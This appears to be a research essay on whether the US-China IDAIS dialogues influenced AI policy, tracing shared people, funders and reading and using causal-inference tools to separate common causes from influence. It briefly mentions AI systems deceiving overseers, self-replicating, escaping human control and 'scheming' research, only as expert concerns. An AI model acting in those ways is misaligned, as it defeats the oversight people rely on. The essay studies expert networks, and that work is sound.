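There is decent evidence of an epistemic community that includes experts in both the US and China. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* compares public statements by technical and policy leaders, and finds that experts in both countries worry about AI systems escaping human control. However, the paper focuses on advanced AI, so it would tend to miss experts who do not think about the subject, and public statements may differ from what people tell their ministries.

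More recent work suggests the same. China Focus' essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes a network of institutions that jointly produce technical knowledge, risk assessments and a shared vocabulary. The network's work intensified while cooperation on policy broke down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records Chinese and Western researchers agreeing on what to study, and rejects the idea of AI as a race between great powers. The text was meant to summarise points of agreement, so it is a poor guide to how much the participants disagree about.

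Differences in priorities are easier to see between the governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that AI safety became a legitimate policy concern in China but ranked below economic growth. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, argues that China has a more dangerous AI safety culture than the United States and wants an approach based on American values. Neither point rules out a transnational community, since scientists can agree even when their governments rank the same danger differently.

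Kalish (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He finds that the AI safety movement had many attributes of an epistemic community but no lasting influence on policy. In the United States, a receptive Biden administration gave way to political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate. In China, some experts had a role in official institutions, but the government put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish blames great-power competition for the movement's lack of lasting influence.

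Kalish's conclusion fits Haas's concession that power limits what experts can achieve. But because the study covers only the two main rivals, it's difficult to separate the effect of their rivalry from that of domestic politics. The study also ends before Xi Jinping's 2026 call to prevent loss of control. Still, if Kalish is right about the earlier years, he weakens both the claims of influence and the competing explanation, because officials may have acted for reasons that owed little to any of these experts.

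### Why the number of communities matters

If a dialogue's participants and a government's advisers belong to one close community, a match between their texts is weak evidence of influence, because a common cause is likely. A match between texts from separate communities, with different funders, methods and reading, is more surprising and so is better evidence that something connected them, either the dialogue or an event that both groups noticed.

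The number of communities also affects how much to trust experts who agree. If twenty experts make errors of similar size and their errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates removes most of the error. If instead the errors of every pair of experts have a correlation *r*, averaging *n* experts is as good as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty experts are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI safety researchers, but even a moderate one would mean that a long list of signatures is much weaker evidence than it seems.

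The studies suggest a fairly close core group, with thinner links to AI ethics and a smaller set of people connecting China with the West. The subject therefore matters when an official text matches a dialogue statement. Self-improving AI and AI that deceives its overseers are among the core group's central concerns, and both are also in the Beijing red lines. If an official text mentions them, any of a large number of people could have introduced them.

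### The charge of monoculture

Critics go further and say that the core group is a monoculture whose members agree because they have learned from each other. Transformer makes this case in some detail, although its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the field's largest funders. Many safety organisations depend on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism. Researchers and funders live in the same few cities, and often share friends, homes and partners. Under those conditions, people may mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can dominate the research agenda.

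The article also quotes a paper that compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues its own aims, with studies of ape language fifty years ago. Researchers who badly wanted to find language in apes over-interpreted what they saw. The paper warns that people already worried about rogue AI could make the same mistake, especially because a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the scheming papers.

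The community is close for practical reasons. The field was small and unfashionable for years, and people who expect dangerous AI soon do not want to wait months for a reviewer. Frazier adds that the community includes people from many countries and disciplines, some of whom would lose money if governments regulated AI heavily. A warning that goes against the speaker's financial interests is harder to dismiss. The range of countries is weaker evidence of independence. Frazier also says that many members came through effective altruism, which has chapters around the world, so people on different continents may have learned the argument from the same book.

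A more direct reply is that experts agree because they have read the same evidence and understood it correctly, just as doctors can agree that smoking causes cancer without being guilty of groupthink. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. In late 2025, its panel of 272 international AI experts assessed 24 risks and placed dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-replication, among the most severe. The panel gave these capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Power centralisation and false information also reached the top five, so the panel was not simply repeating the core group's concerns.

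The study by Saeri and colleagues gives limited support to the idea that AI safety experts form an epistemic community. It defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, and such a loss is much less severe than extinction. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons between rounds. Anonymity reduces deference to famous experts, but the answers are no longer independent by the last round. Some of the panellists are also AI safety researchers.

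AI safety experts probably agree partly because they have seen the same evidence and partly because they share a social circle, in proportions that differ from one claim to another. Anyone can observe that a model has broken into a computer network, but predictions about how a future system will behave depend more on theory, and therefore on whose work an expert has read. The source of the agreement matters a great deal for deciding whether to believe the experts, but less for deciding whether a dialogue influenced a government, because shared evidence and a shared social circle can each be a common cause of the dialogue's conclusions and the government's policy.

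## Which people, funders and texts do the dialogues share with official bodies?

All four founders of IDAIS work on the International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence that governments commissioned in 2023. The dialogues' largest known funder also pays for policy think tanks and for a research group that has supplied writers for that report. Several of the scientists had signed a public warning about extinction before the first dialogue. IDAIS and governments therefore had many sources in common, but it is harder to establish how much those sources explain, because a shared adviser or donor shows only that an idea could have spread that way.

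### People

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to a joint scientific briefing on AI. Countries at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support it in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Bengio (2025) describes the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report*, as the work of 96 experts, including people nominated by 30 governments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. Both editions cover AI's capabilities, its risks and how to manage them, but neither recommends specific policies.

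The table shows how many people in each role had signed an IDAIS statement. The 2025 column is based on the 47 people listed in FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* as having signed at Ditchley, Beijing or Venice. The 2026 column adds the 11 who first signed in Shanghai, from International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. The second edition does not name the government nominees, so that figure comes from the British government's notice *International AI Safety Report* as it stood in July 2025, when two countries had yet to nominate anyone.

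| Role in the report | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 of 1 (Bengio) | 1 of 1 (Bengio) |
| Senior advisers | 6 of 32 (Felten, Hinton, Russell, Song, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang) | 4 of 24 (Hinton, Russell, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang) |
| Writers, including lead writers | 1 of 30 (Seger) | 1 of 33 (Seger) |
| Government nominees | 1 of 33 (Yi Zeng, for China) | 1 of 31 (Yi Zeng, for China) |
| Secretariat | 1 of 10 (Prud'homme) | 1 of 14 (Prud'homme) |
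| Informal reviewers | no list | 4 of 71 (Cuéllar, Gleave, Hendrycks, Ó hÉigeartaigh) |

Nine of the 96 experts behind the 2025 edition had signed an IDAIS statement, including the chair and almost a fifth of the senior advisers. Among the writers, only Elizabeth Seger had signed.

The report's writers therefore hardly overlap with IDAIS. As Bengio and colleagues explain, outside specialists review early drafts, and then government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined draft. The writing team uses their comments where it thinks they are appropriate. Yao and Zhang could suggest changes but could not insist on them. Bengio could do much more because the chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. If the report and an IDAIS statement share an idea that few other people were promoting, he is the most likely link. This inference rests on his position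 and does not assume that he passed ideas between them.

The overlap looks larger as a share of the dialogue's signatories. ITU names 19 signatories of the Ditchley statement, and eight of them later contributed to the 2025 edition.

The organisers of both projects may have wanted the same eminent scientists, since few Turing Award winners have publicly expressed concern about extreme risks. Or Bengio may have brought in Yao and Zhang because he had just worked with them at Ditchley. In that case the overlap would be partly an effect of the dialogue, and a critic who treated it as a rival explanation would wrongly deny IDAIS credit for it. The contributor lists don't show who invited whom.

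Other signatories hold official posts, and several Chinese ones advise their own government. Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, runs Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Sebastian Hallensleben signed the Venice statement while chairing the European committee that drafts technical standards for AI. Karine Perset, then acting head of the AI division at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, signed at Ditchley. Some government nominees to the safety report are also colleagues of signatories. Singapore's nominee, Denise Wong, has the same job title at the same regulator as Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice. This is a much weaker link than one person serving in both a dialogue and an official body, because two colleagues may never have discussed the dialogues.

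Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The United Nations chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, and the General Assembly appointed them, so it would be a stretch to call the panel an extension of IDAIS.

Governments can also hear from these experts without IDAIS's help. Singapore held its own scientific exchanges on AI safety in April 2025 and May 2026, which produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* and its predecessor. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Fynn Heide* (2025) lists Heide, the Safe AI Forum's director, as a contributor. If a Singaporean official picked up an idea from Heide there, the Forum would have influenced the official, but the dialogues might not have.

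Less famous people also connect the two sides. Heide used to work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. Two of the Forum's researchers, Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan, did too, according to their FAR.AI profiles. Sam Manning of the same centre helped write both editions of the safety report, and the centre reviewed both. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, whose founder signed in Shanghai, also helped write both. These people could have learned the same arguments from each other years before anyone drafted a dialogue statement.

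### Money

FAR.AI had always meant to house the Safe AI Forum only temporarily, and it announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that the separation was complete. One formal link remains through FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, who sits on the Forum's board in a personal capacity. He also signed the statements of the first four dialogues.

Public records show about $2.1 million in grants to the Forum or to IDAIS, from three donors:

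- Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the Forum's work on AI policy, according to Good Ventures, the foundation associated with it.
- Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave $500,000 for IDAIS in 2024, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*.
- The Packard Foundation gave IDAIS $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, according to Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

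Coefficient Giving therefore supplied a little over half of the recorded money. Its true share could be lower, since there may be other donors, and partners such as the Berggruen Institute in Venice may have paid some of the meeting costs. Unlike the other recorded donors, Packard is a general foundation, and it made its 2026 grant under a programme for democracy, rights and governance, so support for IDAIS extends beyond donors who specialise in AI risk.

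The Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest for scientists who propose rules for those labs. It still has some indirect ties to the industry. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists among FAR.AI's 2025 funders a safety fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Neither tie deserves much weight. Tallinn pays for scientists to demand binding limits on AI, which does not obviously protect his investment in Anthropic, and the Safe AI Forum was separating from FAR.AI by the time the safety fund's money arrived.

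#### A small field with a few large donors

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces how donors and researchers in this field became so close. It defines the sector as the people and organisations that try to reduce extreme AI risks through private philanthropy. The sector grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their members had argued on the same mailing lists for more than a decade before Nick Bostrom, the Oxford institute's founder, drew on their ideas in his book *Superintelligence*. The rationalist movement, which tries to improve human reasoning, and effective altruism later shaped the culture of the sector that Shazeda Ahmed's team studied.

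The same circle had early ties to the companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who was MIRI's lead donor at the time and then became DeepMind's first investor.

Campos and Schiff think that the two institutes' early concepts have lasted. Researchers still use "alignment" and "corrigibility", which means an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Campos and Schiff also think these ideas influenced policy, and cite the creation of the US government's AI Safety Institute as evidence. That evidence is weak, because the word "safety" in the institute's name doesn't show which community officials had listened to, and Campos and Schiff themselves note that the AI ethics movement was unusually successful at getting its concerns into government documents.

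Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Siméon Campos as the founder of SaferAI, a safety organisation, and he informally reviewed the 2026 safety report. Despite these ties to the field, he and Schiff discuss the criticism, from an article by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Nelson has been a senior adviser to both editions of the safety report, as has Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic about predictions of AI catastrophe. The report's advisers are thus a more varied group than the signatories of the dialogues, which makes it harder to treat the report as the work of the same network.

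The funding is less varied. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving donated $400 million to AI safety in 2025, in 226 grants. The next largest donor it lists, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. With one donor that far ahead, any two AI safety organisations are likely to have a funder in common, so a shared funder is weak evidence that they worked together.

#### Did the same donors pay for research that governments used?

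The funders did support organisations that contributed to the safety report. The best-documented example is Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a 2025 grant to Epoch of $4,132,488 for general support. Epoch's Anson Ho was a writer for both editions of the report, and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu was a writer for the first. The grant came too late to pay for the first edition, whose writers finished in December 2024, but it could have covered some of Ho's time on the second.

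Open Philanthropy also recommended $1,461,194 for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and $828,049 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, both policy think tanks. Its programme director for AI governance, Luke Muehlhauser, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, as did Gleave. A senior person at the dialogues' largest known donor therefore publicly supports the kind of policy that IDAIS proposed in Beijing.

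Tallinn's connections to policy are more direct. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group whose president, Max Tegmark, signed the Ditchley and Shanghai statements. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2026), the institute's leaders write that they "helped shape" the EU's AI law "through years of dedicated policy work". This is the group's account of its own success, and it deserves the same caution as Ya-Qin Zhang's praise for IDAIS. But it shows that Tegmark had a way to reach European lawmakers that did not depend on the dialogues. According to Digital Watch, Tallinn and Stuart Russell also spoke in the same session as Gobind Singh Deo, a Malaysian minister, at the 2026 summit in India.

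Grant databases give a recipient and an amount, and the safety report's contributor lists give each writer's employer. Neither shows who paid for a particular writer's time, and an organisation can spend a general-support grant on anything from salaries to rent. None of the grants described here went to a government or to the report's secretariat, which is staffed by Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

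These records also contain no sign that a donor told anyone what to sign or write. Bengio, Hinton and Yao were famous long before the Forum existed and had little to gain from pleasing its funders. Bengio writes that the British government agreed to give the report's authors complete independence. Tallinn delegates some decisions about his own giving. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) describes a round of about $19.9 million on which twelve recommenders advised.

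Donors can still affect a debate without dictating anyone's views, by choosing which groups and meetings to fund. If a donor supports people who are already worried about AI, more of them may end up contributing to both a dialogue and a government report. Money seems more likely to act as a common cause in this way than through a funder's instructions, although it would leave almost no evidence.

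### Reading

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Hinton, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang signed it, five months before the Ditchley meeting. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, signed too, so at least one American legislator had endorsed IDAIS's central concern before IDAIS existed.

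The statement could explain why scientists and politicians both began to speak about extinction, but not a match on any particular policy, because it doesn't propose one. The Ditchley text, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, is already more specific. It gives governments, especially those of the leading AI nations, the job of preventing worst-case outcomes and reining in "reckless competition".

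This shared text also had a shared funder. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* reproduces an Open Philanthropy note that records a $1,866,559 grant to the Center and mentions earlier support from April 2023, the month before the statement.

A more detailed candidate is "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024. Its authors included Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell and Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the 2025 safety report. They had circulated an early version in October 2023, the month of the Ditchley meeting. It made the same one-third spending request as the Ditchley statement. The fraction is fairly distinctive, so an official who proposed it probably got it from this group. But the official could have read the paper, read the statement or talked to someone involved in both, and only reading the statement would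 count as influence by the dialogue's text.

Introductory courses are another possible source, but their influence is much harder to trace. BlueDot Impact, which receives money from Coefficient Giving, teaches the basic arguments about AI risk to people who want to work on the problem, including in government. A syllabus shows what students were assigned to read, but to show that a course was a common cause of two particular texts, a researcher would need to know that someone who worked on each text had taken the course or had learned the argument from someone who had.

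The safety report is now one of the shared texts. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. They also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Two months later the London dialogue discussed cyberattacks and biological misuse. Any government that warned about either danger after that could have relied on the report, which it had helped to commission, rather than on the dialogue.

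### Events

Experts and officials also respond to the same news. The 2025 safety report is an unusually clear example. Writing ended on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then released early test results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio and many other experts had thought was out of reach. Before the report came out in January, Bengio added a note to tell readers that AI had become more capable since the report's risk assessment was written. OpenAI's announcement was enough to prompt this change to a document for governments within a few weeks, with no IDAIS meeting in between.

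News about Mythos could likewise have affected the London dialogue. Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it was restricting access to the model, according to Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. The scientists met at the Royal Society ten days later, from 17 to 19 April, as Tsinghua University reports, and drafted their statement there.

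The organisers had already advertised a fifth dialogue for early 2026, so Mythos can't be the reason they met. It may not be the reason they chose cyberattacks either. In March, Heide led a delegation to Beijing to discuss AI safety with Yao and others, according to Tsinghua University. If the two had settled on cyberattacks by then, Mythos would explain why the London statement was urgent better than it would explain why the statement was about cyberattacks.

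In the same month as the London meeting, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar, California, to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons, according to Herzog and colleagues. An official who warned about AI and biological weapons that summer might have heard about the danger from someone at either meeting, read about it in the February report, or learned of it from his own government's tests.

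## How can a shared source make a dialogue look influential?

If a dialogue and a government draw on the same experts, reading and news, the dialogue's ideas will appear in official texts far more often than other ideas do, even if no official ever reads the dialogue's statement. So the repeated matches that organisers tend to cite are to be expected even when a dialogue has no influence.

### The causal diagram

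Let C mean that an idea is current in the expert community, D that it appears in a dialogue statement, and P that it appears in an official text. In a causal diagram, an arrow stands for a direct cause. One arrow runs from C to D, because participants bring ideas they already discuss at work. Another runs from C to P, because members of the same community advise ministries and write papers officials read. The disagreement about IDAIS is over whether a third arrow runs from D to P and, if so, how strong it is.

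Without that third arrow, the diagram is a fork. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach analysed forks in a book published in 1956, after his death. According to his common-cause principle, if two events occur together more often than chance would predict and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the example of a barometer whose mercury drops before a storm. A fall in air pressure causes both the drop and the storm, and the barometer has no effect on the storm.

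A common cause C of D and P has to meet four conditions:

- D and P are independent when C is present.
- D and P are independent when C is absent.
- C makes D more likely.
- C makes P more likely.

Together these conditions guarantee that D and P are correlated. "Independent given C" means that once you know whether C holds, learning whether D holds doesn't help you predict P. In symbols, Pr(D and P | C) = Pr(D | C) × Pr(P | C), where the bar means "given". If the air pressure has fallen, a storm is just as likely whether the barometer works or is broken and its mercury stays put. Likewise, if a dialogue has no influence, then among ideas already current among AI experts, the ones it adopted will reach official texts no more often than the ones it left out.

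### A dialogue with no effect

Suppose an idea has a 0.3 probability of being current among experts. If it is current, it enters a dialogue statement with probability 0.6 and an official text with probability 0.5. If it isn't, each probability is 0.05. Suppose also that the dialogue has no effect on the official text. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how the fork works. The table gives the average result for 1,000 ideas.

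| | In the dialogue statement | Of these, in an official text | Not in the statement | Of these, in an official text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current among experts (300) | 180 | 90 (50%) | 120 | 60 (50%) |
| Not current (700) | 35 | 1.75 (5%) | 665 | 33.25 (5%) |
| All ideas (1,000) | 215 | 91.75 (43%) | 785 | 93.25 (12%) |

The bottom row shows that, overall, 43% of the dialogue's ideas reach an official text, against 12% of the others. The rows above it show that the dialogue had no effect on an idea's chances. The gap appears because about 84% of the dialogue's ideas were already current among experts, compared with 15% of the rest. Someone who saw only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that the dialogue more than tripled an idea's chances.

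Real influence would be hard to detect against this background. Suppose the dialogue raises a current idea's chance of official adoption from 50% to 60%. The share of the dialogue's ideas that reach official texts would then rise from 43% to 51%, a difference of fewer than two matches in a sample of twenty ideas.

A dialogue could look successful even if it made officials less likely to adopt its ideas. If it lowered a current idea's chance of reaching official texts from 50% to 40%, those texts would still include 34% of the dialogue's ideas, nearly three times the rate for other ideas. Guest and colleagues warn that a badly managed dialogue can reduce its participants' influence, and they mention that the Johnson administration kept its distance from Pugwash because it feared attacks for dealing with communists.

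To correct for the shared source, a researcher can compare ideas within a row of the table, but she has to know which ideas were current. Suppose she decides this by searching earlier papers and correctly classifies 80% of each kind of idea. Among the ideas she labels current, 48% of those in the dialogue statement reach an official text, against 24% of the others. Her adjustment has removed only part of the false effect, and the remaining gap still looks like influence. The gap remains because some of the ideas she labels current were not, and both the dialogue and the government tended to ignore those.

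### Limits of the common-cause explanation

Reichenbach's principle doesn't settle whether a particular coincidence had a common cause. In one of his examples, the leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe often fall ill on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants. With the encyclopedia's numbers, the food is tainted one night in ten, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. When both are ill, there is about an 88% chance that the food was tainted, but on roughly one such night in eight it was fine and they fell ill separately.

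Claims that a dialogue influenced policy usually concern a single case. For example, the London scientists warned about cyberattacks two months before the Five Eyes agencies did. Even if shared sources explain most such matches, they may not explain this one. An official can also know an idea from his advisers and still take a particular sentence from a dialogue statement.

A resemblance between two texts is also different from a correlation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, the similar bones of human hands, bat wings and whale fins are good evidence of a common ancestor, but nobody infers this by comparing frequencies. Similarly, one distinctive passage in both a dialogue statement and a law may be good evidence of a connection. This evidence differs in kind from a high rate of matches, and the worked example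 doesn't undermine it.

A common cause can produce a correlation only if it varies between cases. Coefficient Giving funds so much of AI safety that its general support can't explain why some of the field's ideas appear in official texts and others don't. To argue that money is the common cause, a sceptic of influence would have to show that some ideas received more funding than others, and that the better-funded ideas were more successful both at dialogues and with governments.

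Holding one common cause fixed is not enough if there are others. Two proposals could be equally common among experts in March 2026, and the news about Mythos could then push one of them into both a dialogue statement and a government warning. A researcher who had measured expert opinion perfectly would still find a correlation between the statement and the warning.

Trends cause a different kind of error. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with high water also tend to have expensive bread, although neither affects the other and they need not share a cause. Dialogue statements and official texts about AI have both multiplied since 2023, so a graph of the two rising together would be very weak evidence that the dialogues influenced policy. But a trend alone isn't enough reason to dismiss a case, since many ordinary causal processes unfold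 over time.

### Galton's problem

Social scientists have known about this difficulty since the 1880s, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs in different societies. Francis Galton objected that the societies might have copied a custom from a single source, in which case they would amount to only one observation.

Gilardi (2012), in *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence*, explains why Galton's problem affects most comparisons of public policy. European countries that banned smoking had seen the American bans, and many countries built their social security systems on either a British or a German model. But policies can also become similar without borrowing, because governments face similar problems or pressure from the same powerful organisation.

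If four governments require safety tests after hearing from the same few advisers, IDAIS organisers should not count this as four separate successes. If all four were responding to the same model release, the dialogues may not have influenced any of them.

*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) shows that independent decisions can easily look like influence. In the model, governments choose between policies, knowing each policy's political slant but not its benefits. In one version, each government learns only from its own experience, while in the other, governments also learn from each other's experiments. The two versions produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for the spread of policies could have come from governments that learned only from their own experience.

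*Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* (Gilardi, 2016) says that research in many areas has established that governments do copy each other. The better studies look for a pattern that copying would produce but coincidence would not. For example, Volden found that American states were more likely to adopt another state's approach to children's health insurance if it had gotten more poor children insured.

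A dialogue statement offers no such track record, because nobody has tried its proposals at the dialogue. If it influences governments, it probably does so more through what Gilardi calls emulation, in which a policy spreads because it has become acceptable, whether or not it works. Emulation is close to the most promising kind of influence for IDAIS, which is making an idea respectable. Gilardi finds emulation hard to measure directly and suggests looking for indirect signs, such as a shift in the burden of proof from a policy's supporters to its opponents.

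### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski studied the more general question of whether a researcher who observes that people in the same group tend to behave alike can tell if the group influences its members. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1993) concludes that this is impossible without prior information about who belongs to which group, and often difficult even with it. He calls this the reflection problem, because the group's average behaviour reflects what its members do.

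A simplified version of his model shows the difficulty. Let *y* be how strongly an expert supports a policy, *m* the average support in the expert's community, and *z* the expert's reading. Then

*y* = *βm* + *γz*

where *β* measures the influence of the community and *γ* the influence of the reading. If everyone in the community has read the same things, everyone's support equals the average, so *m* = *βm* + *γz*. Solving for *m* gives

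*m* = *γz* / (1 − *β*)

A researcher can observe only the ratio *γ* / (1 − *β*). If it equals 2, the reading may have an effect of 2 while the experts ignore each other (*β* = 0), or it may have an effect of 1 that the experts' influence on each other doubles (*β* = 0.5). The data are the same in both cases, so collecting more won't show which is true.

The problem is less severe when members of a community have read different things. But Manski shows that a researcher can separate what defines the groups from what directly affects behaviour only if the two are related, but not too closely. This method suits AI safety poorly because it is unclear who belongs to the community, and many of its members learned the arguments from the same forums and courses.

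Manski's negative results apply only to data on behaviour. He names two other sources of evidence, experiments that assign people to groups at random and people's own statements about why they acted. Nobody is likely to assign ministers to dialogues at random, but Ya-Qin Zhang's remark that governments use IDAIS statements as a reference is testimony, so the reflection problem does not apply to it, whatever its other weaknesses. Manski takes no position on whether groups influence their members, and thinks economists and sociologists have continued to disagree because the available data fit both views.

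### Why a map of the network isn't enough

A more detailed picture of who knows whom might seem to help. Cosma Rohilla Shalizi and Andrew Thomas, two statisticians, argue that it usually doesn't. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start with the question that parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Suppose that Joey jumps and his friend Ian follows. Among the possible explanations are these:

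- Joey's example inspired Ian, which is influence, or contagion.
- They became friends because they both like jumping off bridges.
- They became friends because they both like roller coasters, and the thrill-seeking behind that taste also makes them jump off bridges.
- They were both on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was tearing itself apart and jumping was safer than staying.

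The two explanations based on friendship are examples of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls the other rival explanation environmental confounding, where people who know each other share the same surroundings. In AI policy, a signatory and an official may know each other because they were already worried about extreme risks (homophily), or Mythos may have alarmed them both (environmental confounding).

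The explanations differ in what would happen if someone intervened. Holding Joey back tends to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influences Ian. Similarly, asking whether a dialogue influenced a government means asking whether cancelling the dialogue would have tended to change what the government did.

Shalizi and Thomas then show why observation alone can't establish whether one friend influenced another when the trait behind their friendship is hidden. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to his hidden trait and, since friends tend to be alike, Joey's trait is a clue to Ian's. Ian's trait affects what Ian does next, so Joey's earlier behaviour predicts Ian's later behaviour even if Ian pays no attention to Joey.

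A dialogue's statement may come before an official warning, but that doesn't show it caused the warning. If scientists who worry about AI tend to notice a danger before officials who worry about AI, their statements will regularly come first without causing the official warnings.

Other researchers had proposed a test based on one-sided friendships. The test assumes that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run from Joey to Ian, while a common cause should not favour either direction. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of 400 people in which people with a similar hidden trait were more likely to be friends and nobody influenced anybody. In 5,000 runs, the test found a difference in the direction that suggests influence about 77% of the time, when it should have done so only about half the time. The imbalance arose because the people named as friends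 differed systematically in the hidden trait from those who named them, and the link between that trait and behaviour was stronger at some levels of the trait than at others.

Even if officials in a dialogue echo scientists more than scientists echo officials, the influence need not run from the scientists. A common cause could produce the same imbalance if officials respond to it more slowly. Scientists can publish a warning as soon as they agree on it, while a ministry has to consult other departments.

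To separate influence from similarity, a researcher needs strong assumptions about the form of the relationships, or measurements of the hidden traits that matter. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of how an online service spread among users of a messaging system. The study matched people on 46 characteristics, but some of the apparent influence could still have come from a trait that nobody recorded. Shalizi and Thomas call the plan of measuring every relevant variable "Utopian".

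Their result is about what we can prove from patterns of behaviour without such help. It doesn't show that influence is rare or rule out other kinds of evidence, such as a drafting record or an official's testimony. They say their criticism is not driven by hostility to the idea of influence.

### Collecting only the matches

People who look for influence often start with ideas that appear in both a dialogue statement and an official text, which adds another bias. In the worked example, about 92 of every 1,000 ideas appear in both, and an organiser could fill a long and accurate report with them even though the dialogue had no effect.

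The list would leave out about 123 ideas that the dialogue adopted and governments did not, and about 93 that only governments adopted. Without these, nobody can calculate the misleading comparison of 43% with 12%, let alone correct it. For IDAIS, a fair count would have to include the request that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety, whether or not any government adopted it.

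Matches also become easier to find as official texts accumulate. If the chances are independent, an idea with a 5% chance of appearing in any one text has a 40% chance of appearing in at least one of ten. A widely discussed idea with a 50% chance of appearing in each text is almost certain to appear in at least one. A claim that a proposal "later appeared in government policy" is therefore weaker if the person making it could choose among dozens of governments and several years of documents.

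Widening the list of ideas in the wrong way can reverse the bias. Suppose a researcher lists every idea that appears in at least one of the two texts. Of the ideas in the dialogue statement, 43% are also in the official text. Every listed idea missing from the statement is in the official text, because otherwise it would not be on the list. Being in the dialogue statement therefore seems to make an idea less likely to reach the official text.

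Statisticians call this collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes in the diagram. Being on the researcher's list is a collider because an idea can get there through either text. Selecting cases by a collider creates a relationship between its causes or distorts an existing one.

Choosing which governments to study can introduce the same bias. In Shalizi and Thomas's diagram, a friendship is a collider because it depends on both friends' traits, and studying only pairs of friends makes those traits look related. A study of IDAIS would select on a similar tie if it included only governments whose officials had met the signatories. Officials who agree to meet scientists about extreme risks probably take those risks seriously already.

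### When the dialogue is part of the route

The community and the dialogue can both help explain a policy, because experts may reach a government through a dialogue. The arrows then run from C to D and from D to P, which makes the dialogue a mediator, a step through which the experts influence policy. Something like this may have happened with Pugwash and the ABM Treaty, and it would be a mistake to deny Pugwash any credit just because the theory behind the treaty came from somewhere else.

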